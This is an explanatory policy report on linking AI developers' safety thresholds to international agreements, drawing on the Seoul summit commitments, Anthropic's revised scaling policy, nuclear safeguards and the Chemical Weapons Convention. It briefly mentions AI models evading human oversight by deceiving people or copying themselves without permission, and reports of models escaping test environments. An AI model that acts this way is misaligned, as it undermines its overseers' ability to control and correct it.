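# Tying AI developers' safety thresholds to international agreements

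## What developers have promised, and why it does not bind states

A safety threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or computing power at which an AI developer must take measures not required below that level. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have published such thresholds for themselves. These models have no fixed use, so the same model can help a student with chemistry homework and, without safeguards, help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Most of the thresholds mark the point at which such misuse, or harmful behaviour by the model itself, becomes likely or grave enough to call for action.

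These thresholds are promises by companies. The main international rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are treaties, which normally only states can join. A company cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, and no treaty mentions the levels of AI capability at which companies say they would stop work. Tying the thresholds to international agreements requires finding a way for governments to owe one another what a company now owes, at most, to its own board and its public.

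Chemical weapons oversight illustrates the practical effect of this gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has 193 member states and a verification system that is binding under international law. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW has no power to make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results or consult the organisation before releasing a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist to design such tests, but that specialist will answer to the company.

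### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document that sets out a developer's thresholds, tests and planned response. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve of these documents in its December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

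A company usually starts from a threat model, a plausible way that an AI model could lead to severe harm, such as by helping a person with little training make a known pathogen. From this it derives a capability threshold, a safety threshold defined by what a model can do. It then tests its models against that threshold before release, and often during training. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the results come close to the threshold, the framework calls for mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk: refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Someone in the company then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue development or release the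 model.

OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpted, has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI does not release a High model until mitigations have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one from start to finish without human help. At that level, OpenAI also requires mitigations during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

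The frameworks differ most on when a developer would halt release or development, which is the part that matters most to anyone drafting an agreement between states. Of the twelve frameworks METR covers, nine include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development. The two groups only partly overlap. Amazon and xAI say when they would hold back a release but set no condition for stopping development, and Cohere's framework has neither. Three of the twelve have no capability thresholds.

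### What companies and ministers agreed at Seoul

The nearest thing to a common text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The original signatories included the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China.

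*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, asks each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework has to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company chose them. The company then has to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. If mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

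The pledge is strongly worded, but the surrounding text weakens it considerably. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. There is no penalty for a breach and no body to determine whether one has occurred. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

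Under one clause that has had too little attention, the companies' thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The signatories have therefore already accepted, on paper, that an agreement between states should shape their thresholds. But until states write an agreement that contains a threshold, companies have very little to align with beyond the general bans on chemical and biological weapons. If only some home governments joined such an agreement, the clause would set different expectations for Zhipu and OpenAI.

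Signature did not always lead to publication, either. METR's twelve frameworks of December 2025 compare with twenty signatories, and no Chinese company is among the twelve. An older list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named Zhipu, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute among those that had yet to publish, and none of the three appears in the later count. (Chinese firms have a separate set of AI safety commitments, which that list describes as mirroring the Seoul text.)

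The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted a parallel document, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It names two model capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or self-copying without permission. The ministers connected the weapons risk to existing arms control law by affirming the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. They did not say what those instruments require of a state whose companies build a model with this capability.

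The ministers said that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigations, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. It quoted Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, as distinguishing the two Seoul texts by saying that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". Under the countries' wording, a government can agree that a risk is severe without having a duty to stop anything. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

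### What Paris and New Delhi did with the thresholds

Nothing the next two summits adopted included the proposals. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Paris, February 2025) contains no threshold and does not mention the ministers' plan to develop any. It commends the earlier summits, and its only reference to the companies' pledges is "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the summit's programme left no room for the companies to report on the frameworks they had promised to publish by then.

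Nearly sixty states signed the Paris statement, including China this time, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. The statement contained no thresholds, so a dispute over them is unlikely to explain the refusals.

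The two governments rejoined the other states a year later in New Delhi. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) was endorsed by 87 states, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia, as well as by the European Union. Its security section recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a "voluntary and non-binding" collection of technical resources. Thresholds are again absent. Companies made new pledges at the summit, but these covered data on how people use AI at work and testing models in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

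In less than two years, the number of signatory states roughly tripled, while the only commitment on thresholds disappeared from the texts. Officials may have kept working on proposals privately. But a government that had lost interest could let the Seoul plan lapse without withdrawing from anything, and other governments had no legal grounds to object.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

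Company promises have also proved easy to revise. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its mitigations kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists mitigations for each capability threshold in two columns. The first contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not commit to alone. Protection of model weights against well-resourced attackers, for instance, is in the second column.

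The company's reason was that its rivals had made no equal pledge. If one developer paused while others carried on, the company wrote in the policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests had often failed to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also conceded that some of the stronger mitigations might be impossible without collective action. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested around that time that no single company could slow down without regulation.

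Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave up less than the headlines suggested. They note that earlier versions already had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version it covered only an "extreme emergency"; the second widened it to let Anthropic lower its own mitigations if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Nor did the company weaken the mitigations it already had in place. Anthropic previously started from a high standard that it could lower if others did not match it, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and raises it if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

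Critics did not accept that this made the change a small one. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled hearing from Anthropic employees "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will cite it as an excuse. Their strongest criticism is that if the problem is one of collective action, as Anthropic says, the company should be pressing harder for regulation than it has been. Still, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not have kept. They also credit Anthropic for its new Risk Reports, which are regular public assessments of the danger from its models, though these rely largely on what the company says about itself.

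The critics seem right about the remedy, and Anthropic's policy partly supports their view. It says that the best arrangement would probably have third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and that countries should harmonise their rules "to avoid a race to the bottom". Anthropic also still promises that, if it has strong evidence that every competitor near the same level can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, it will hold back its own most capable models until it can do the same. States make similar bargains in arms control, where each accepts a limit because the others do. The weakness is that Anthropic has to find out for itself what its rivals are doing, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

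Anthropic (2026) lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. One clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and another rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the policy's own rules, the board must approve such changes in consultation with a trust that forms part of the company's governance, but no government has to consent.

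### Four levels of commitment

People speak loosely of developers and governments having "committed" to thresholds, and the word covers four quite different things.

| Level | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company, until it rewrites the promise | Criticism and loss of trust; no legal penalty under the promise itself | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
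| Political commitment between states | Governments, as a matter of policy and reputation | Diplomatic reproach; other states have no legal claim | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| National law | Companies and people within the state's jurisdiction | Whatever fines, orders or other penalties the law provides | California's Senate Bill 53 |
| Treaty obligation | States that have consented to the treaty | Legal responsibility towards the other parties, and any remedy in the treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |

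A law can make a company's promise legally binding. California's law, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own framework can be breaking the law. But the legislature can repeal that law, and it does little about a competitor that trains and sells its models elsewhere, which is the kind of competitor Anthropic's argument is about.

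A treaty obligation can reach further, since it binds each party towards the others and also binds later governments. In practice, it isn't always stronger than national law. Most treaties have no police force to enforce them, many let a party withdraw after giving notice, and the other parties may be able to respond to a serious breach only by suspending their own obligations. A fine under national law can hurt a company sooner. A treaty also doesn't usually bind companies directly. The state accepts the duty and then has to impose it at home through legislation or a licence, so a treaty threshold would affect an AI developer only once its own government had joined the treaty and taken that step.

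## How nuclear agreements turned numbers and voluntary rules into obligations

From the late 1960s onwards, governments decided how much nuclear material was too much and bound themselves to one another to respect those limits. A simple ban would not have worked, because a power station and a bomb programme can use the same uranium and much of the same equipment. Governments instead built a mixture of treaty duties, inspection manuals, informal export lists and, in Iran's case, an unsigned deal.

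### Article III and the inspection agreements

The system centres on the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III makes that promise verifiable by requiring the same states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whether a ministry or a private power company holds it.

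Article III of the treaty obliges each state to negotiate a second agreement with the IAEA. The treaty itself sets no plutonium quantities or inspection frequency. Talks had to start within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the day of joining for states that came later, and the agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. States could therefore accept the principle of inspection before anyone had settled the methods, but this led to delays. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992.

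Under the standard agreement, a plant's operator keeps records of its nuclear material, and the state collects these and reports them to the IAEA, which checks the reports with its own measurements. The operator is accountable to the state, which is accountable to the IAEA.

For its first two decades this system concentrated on material that states had declared. Then, in the early 1990s, inspectors found undeclared material and activities in states that had full safeguards agreements, Iraq being the best-known case. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the reform that followed as an effort to verify the "completeness" of a state's declaration as well as its "correctness". It led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. (Hidden computing power would pose much the same problem for an AI agreement.)

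### The numbers inspectors work with

The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency pairs it with a conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
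|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or another unirradiated compound; 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures count only uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the same amount as 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20%.

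Conversion times determine how quickly inspectors need to notice a loss. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says detection time should roughly equal conversion time if a state already has the necessary plants, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA's traditional goals are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for everything else. A month is too long for metal, which a prepared state could convert in seven to ten days.

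Critics also object to the 8 kg figure because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA replies that a significant quantity, unlike a critical mass (the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction), allows for losses during manufacture. This reply is reasonable for a state building its first bomb but less convincing for a state with a good design.

The standard safeguards agreement refers to detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material and leaves the IAEA to set the amounts in kilograms. The IAEA's glossary lists them as values "currently in use". This arrangement is useful to a drafter because the IAEA could lower the plutonium figure without asking every party to ratify an amendment.

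The agreement itself does contain another number, a threshold of one effective kilogram. This unit weights material by its quality. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 4% counts as 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 2% counts as 0.4. A site that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram is a "facility", and one that uses less falls into a separate category. Amount and enrichment both matter, and the formula lets a single threshold account for both.

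### When a plant's accounts do not balance

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, begins the year with 40 kg of plutonium in stock. During the year it receives 800 kg and ships out 790 kg. Its books should therefore show 50 kg at the end. The operator shuts down the plant, measures what is there and finds 44 kg. The IAEA's formula for material unaccounted for is

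(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock = (40 + 800 − 790) − 44 = 6 kg.

Six kilograms is three-quarters of a significant quantity. An honest operator could easily report a shortfall that large, because plutonium in a plant like this is a liquid or powder, and every weighing and sample carries an error. The IAEA expects the uncertainty at a plutonium reprocessing plant to be about 1%, expressed as a standard deviation, which is 8 kg for 800 kg of plutonium. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that has lost nothing will show a shortfall of 6 kg or more in over a fifth of years.

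If the inspectors raised an alarm only when the shortfall passed 13 kg, they would get a false alarm in about one year in twenty. But someone who stole exactly 8 kg, enough for a bomb by the agency's measure, would have roughly a three-in-four chance of not setting off the alarm. The problem is worse at larger plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, one standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

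So the inspectors supplement the annual balance with other checks. They look for plutonium stuck in pipes and filters, take their own samples to test the operator's instruments, compare one plant's shipping records with the next plant's receipts, and add up the differences over several years in case someone is removing a little at a time. Cameras, seals and visits during the year help catch a sudden theft, which a yearly count would reveal too late.

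The arithmetic is much easier at a site where the material consists of whole fuel assemblies. Inspectors can count the assemblies, the balance should come to zero, and any gap needs explaining.

The IAEA therefore uses a significant quantity as a goal for designing inspections, not as a limit that triggers a penalty. If there is a shortfall, the agency questions the country. If the answers are bad enough, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, decides whether the country has broken its agreement and, if so, reports it to the UN Security Council.

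### The suppliers' lists

Article III also bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply. The treaty does not list this equipment. An exporter asked to sell a pump or high-strength tubing could not tell from Article III whether the sale was lawful, and a cautious government could lose the order to a lax one.

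A group of supplier states began meeting in 1971 under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to settle what the phrase meant. In 1974 the Zangger Committee published a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. The committee could not bind anyone. Its members told the IAEA, in matching letters, that they would apply the list.

India tested a nuclear device that same year, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines, published in 1978, went further than the Zangger list. Because the group was informal, it could also include France, a major exporter that did not join the treaty until 1992.

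The lists gained legal force in two ways. Member governments wrote them into their export licensing laws, so a company that ships a listed item without a licence commits an offence under domestic law. The 1997 Additional Protocol also used the suppliers' trigger list as the basis for an annex of items whose export a state must report to the IAEA. The annex includes quantities, so a state must report heavy water exports, for example, when they exceed 200 kg of deuterium atoms to any one country in twelve months. States that accept the protocol are legally bound to report on items that suppliers had first listed voluntarily.

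An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement. A treaty could require parties to control models with "severe" capabilities and let a smaller group of states decide which test results qualify. But such a group can also make exceptions to its own rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in 2008 when it exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, largely because the United States wanted to sell India reactors.

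### Inspections by invitation

The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. It defines them as the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected that inspectors would burden their nuclear companies and perhaps learn their trade secrets, while American competitors would face no inspections. The United States and Britain responded in 1967 by offering to open their civilian plants to inspection. All five eventually concluded voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA.

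Once in force, such an agreement is legally binding, but the state chooses which facilities to offer, the IAEA selects some of them for inspection, and the state may withdraw material. The IAEA's conclusions therefore cover only the material it safeguards at the selected sites. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA found this material in the five states had either stayed in peaceful use or left the inspection system in a way the agreements allow. For a state with a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can go further and conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

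Voluntary offers at least partly met the complaint about unequal burdens, and they helped get the treaty accepted. They are nearly worthless as a check on the five states, and nobody designed them to be one. An AI agreement that copied them would make inspection voluntary in the United States and China, where developers train most of the leading models, and compulsory in countries with much less to inspect.

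### The Iran deal and the return of sanctions

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The plan was a political commitment that no government signed or ratified as a treaty, but its limits were far more exact than anything in the NPT. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, or the equivalent in other forms. For ten years it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type.

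Six days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal and called on states to support it. Most lawyers do not regard that wording as an order. The binding part provided that the sanctions the Council had earlier imposed on Iran would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the first agreed steps. The IAEA reported this in January 2016.

The resolution also set out a procedure, usually called snapback, for restoring the sanctions. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it failed, six earlier resolutions would apply again. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could veto only the continued relief, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no.

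The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. When the United States tried to start snapback in 2020, almost every other member of the Council held that it had given up that right by leaving the deal. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. By the time Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to that level, which contains over ten significant quantities of uranium-235.

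France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025 that Iran was not keeping the deal. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four of fifteen votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return of sanctions by six months failed by the same margin, and the old sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called this unlawful, arguing that the European states had themselves failed to keep the deal, and in October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired.

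Snapback worked as designed. Ten years after it was written, three governments used it to restore binding sanctions on Iran over the objections of Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council. But it did not keep Iran within the limits, and it cannot make Russia or China enforce sanctions they regard as void. It also depended on there being earlier sanctions to restore, which the Council had spent years imposing before it could offer to suspend them. No state is under UN sanctions for training an AI model, so an AI agreement would have to create penalties before it could make their return automatic.

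### The 150-kiloton dispute

States that agree on almost everything else can still be divided over a number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. They settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and continued testing underground.

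Eleven years later, on 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides accepted the figure, but they took sixteen years to agree on how to tell whether a test had exceeded it.

From abroad, the main evidence was the shaking of the ground. Seismologists convert the magnitude of the tremor, m, into the yield of the explosion in kilotons, Y, with a formula of the form

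m = a + b log₁₀ Y.

For large underground tests, b is roughly 0.75. The value of a depends on the rock. Hot rock beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs much of the signal, whereas the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a bigger tremor there. If an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.3 too low, the estimated yield is 2.5 times the true yield, and a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 375 kilotons.

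Estimates of a test's yield varied even when they accounted correctly for the geology. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, put the uncertainty at a factor of two and called the treaty basically unverifiable, since a 150-kiloton test would sometimes register as 300. Sceptics worried more about the opposite error, because a 300-kiloton test might appear to be within the limit. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation". Several American seismologists replied that the government had not corrected enough for the rock and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

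The treaty could have settled much of this, because its original protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of some past tests for calibration. But the two sides had to exchange the data only once the treaty was ratified, and American opponents of ratification argued that the treaty could not be verified. Both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

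In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The visiting scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the rate at which the cable shortened gave the wave's speed, from which they could calculate the yield without relying on distant seismic stations. Seismologists could then compare the known yield with the tremor they had recorded.

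A new protocol followed, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. Each side had to let the other use seismic monitoring and the cable method (hydrodynamic measurement) for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and carry out on-site inspection for those above 35 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). These duties began at a third of the legal limit or less, so a test declared at 50 kilotons could turn out to be twice as large and still be legal. The National Academies credit the treaty's "extensive, close cooperation" with bringing the two sides to a common understanding of how magnitude relates to yield at their sites.

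The two sides had also agreed on what to do about small mistakes. A bomb's designers cannot predict its yield exactly, so one intended for 140 kilotons might produce 160. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, describes their understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could demand consultations about them. This left "slight" undefined, which a determined cheat could have exploited. But a rule with no tolerance would have turned ordinary engineering errors into treaty violations.

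### How far the analogy holds

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons has become routine. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from one for the other. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model. Chakravorti (2026) defended the comparison in *Foreign Policy*, arguing that AI has more in common with nuclear weapons than with electricity or the Industrial Revolution and citing the systemic risks, the need for coordination and the inadequate early institutions.

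A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the news site Minval republished in Russian, makes four strong objections to using nuclear agreements as a model for AI. Inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies build AI for profit and move faster than governments can regulate. Nuclear technology has relatively few uses, but AI is spreading through nearly every part of the economy. Finally, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, and AI has had no such event. Recent reports of models escaping their test environments have alarmed Washington without yet producing lasting political pressure.

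The essay also questions whether the nuclear system deserves its reputation. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs largely because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to acquire nuclear weapons and succeeded.

The usual reply to the objection about counting is that inspectors could track advanced chips instead of models. The essay itself cites a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips. Defenders can add that the IAEA doesn't count perfectly either, as the reprocessing plant shows. But this answers only half of the objection, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Copying its weights leaves nothing missing for an inspector to find, whereas stealing 8 kg of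 plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short. Nuclear-style accounting might therefore help to control who can train a large model, but it would be of little use once the weights have leaked. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns for similar reasons that the analogy encourages false hopes of stopping models from spreading.

AI's origins in the private sector weaken the comparison with nuclear technology less than it first appears. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) rightly contrasts them with the state-controlled origins of nuclear technology, but nuclear safeguards mostly concern civilian plants, many of them in private hands, and the suppliers' lists govern what companies sell. The more important difference is who takes the most dangerous decision. As War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project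 Mindset* observes, the head of an AI company can release a model that may eventually harm millions of people, and the nuclear world has no real equivalent of that public release.

Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, though fewer than AI, and the NPT had to allow for them. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear energy, and Article III requires that safeguards not hamper economic development. This worked because inspectors had to check only a limited set of sites and materials. Inspectors could not check everyone who uses an AI model, but they might be able to check the few companies that can train the most capable ones.

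Nuclear history also weakens the last objection somewhat. The NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima, so the shock alone did not produce it. Two later reforms followed events that killed nobody. India's test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the discoveries of the early 1990s led to the Additional Protocol. Governments seem able to tighten an existing system after a serious scare, but it is much less certain that a scare is enough to make them create one.

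Methods that depend on the physical properties of uranium and plutonium transfer badly to AI, which rules out most material accounting, except possibly for chips. The legal methods transfer better because they dealt with uncertainty and distrust. A drafter could put a general duty in the treaty and keep the numbers in a technical document that experts can revise. Suppliers could agree on a list before the treaty has many members, and their group could include governments that refuse to join the treaty. Parties could make testing compulsory well below the level at which a model becomes unacceptable, and agree in advance how to treat a marginal result.

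Joint measurement is the most attractive practice to borrow and perhaps the hardest. American and Soviet scientists disagreed about how large an explosion had been, but they shared a unit, the kiloton. AI developers have no comparable unit for how much a model helps a novice to make a pathogen, and two competent laboratories can get different answers because they asked different questions. Governments could still run the same tests on the same model and compare results, and they could begin without a treaty in force, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that the harder and more urgent work is governing AI at home before attempting international frameworks. The nuclear record partly supports this, since the suppliers' lists constrained exporters only once governments had put them into national law.

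## How the Chemical Weapons Convention reached private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear treaty because it had to regulate an ordinary civilian industry. Factories worldwide handle chemicals that could be used as weapons, nearly all of them to make dyes, pesticides, plastics or medicines. Most customers of AI developers likewise have peaceful purposes.

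In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment observed that past arms control had little direct effect on private industry, apart from rare cases such as inspections of missile plants. States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

### A ban defined by purpose

The OPCW's consolidated text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

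Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and it is not a chemical weapon when a city buys it to disinfect drinking water, but it becomes one if an army drops it on a village. The treaty's reference to quantities matters because inspectors cannot observe intent. For example, a small laboratory would struggle to justify holding ten tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient for research.

Under this criterion, a newly invented poison is illegal as a weapon from the day somebody makes it. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, regard the criterion as one of the main reasons the treaty has stayed relevant, since it prohibits certain purposes rather than the technology.

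### The schedules and their quantities

Inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical, so they need a list of chemicals, although the ban does not depend on one. The treaty has three lists, called schedules, which in its words "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 contains chemicals, many of them precursors, that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in bulk, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used in the First World War.

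A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must make most of them at a single small facility, which the OPCW inspects. A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them.

For all other chemicals, a site's duties depend on how much it handles in a year. The Schedule 2 quantities apply to production, processing and consumption, while the others apply only to production.

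| Chemicals | The state must declare a site above | The OPCW may inspect a site above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes altogether, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

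The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide to the declaration forms, explains how to total a site's production of a chemical. If three plants on one site make 20, 25 and 15 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg limit, the company declares nothing, because the total is 60 kg. Once the total passes 100 kg, the company must submit a separate form for each plant. A company therefore cannot avoid declaring by dividing production among plants on the same site, though it might by dividing it among separate sites.

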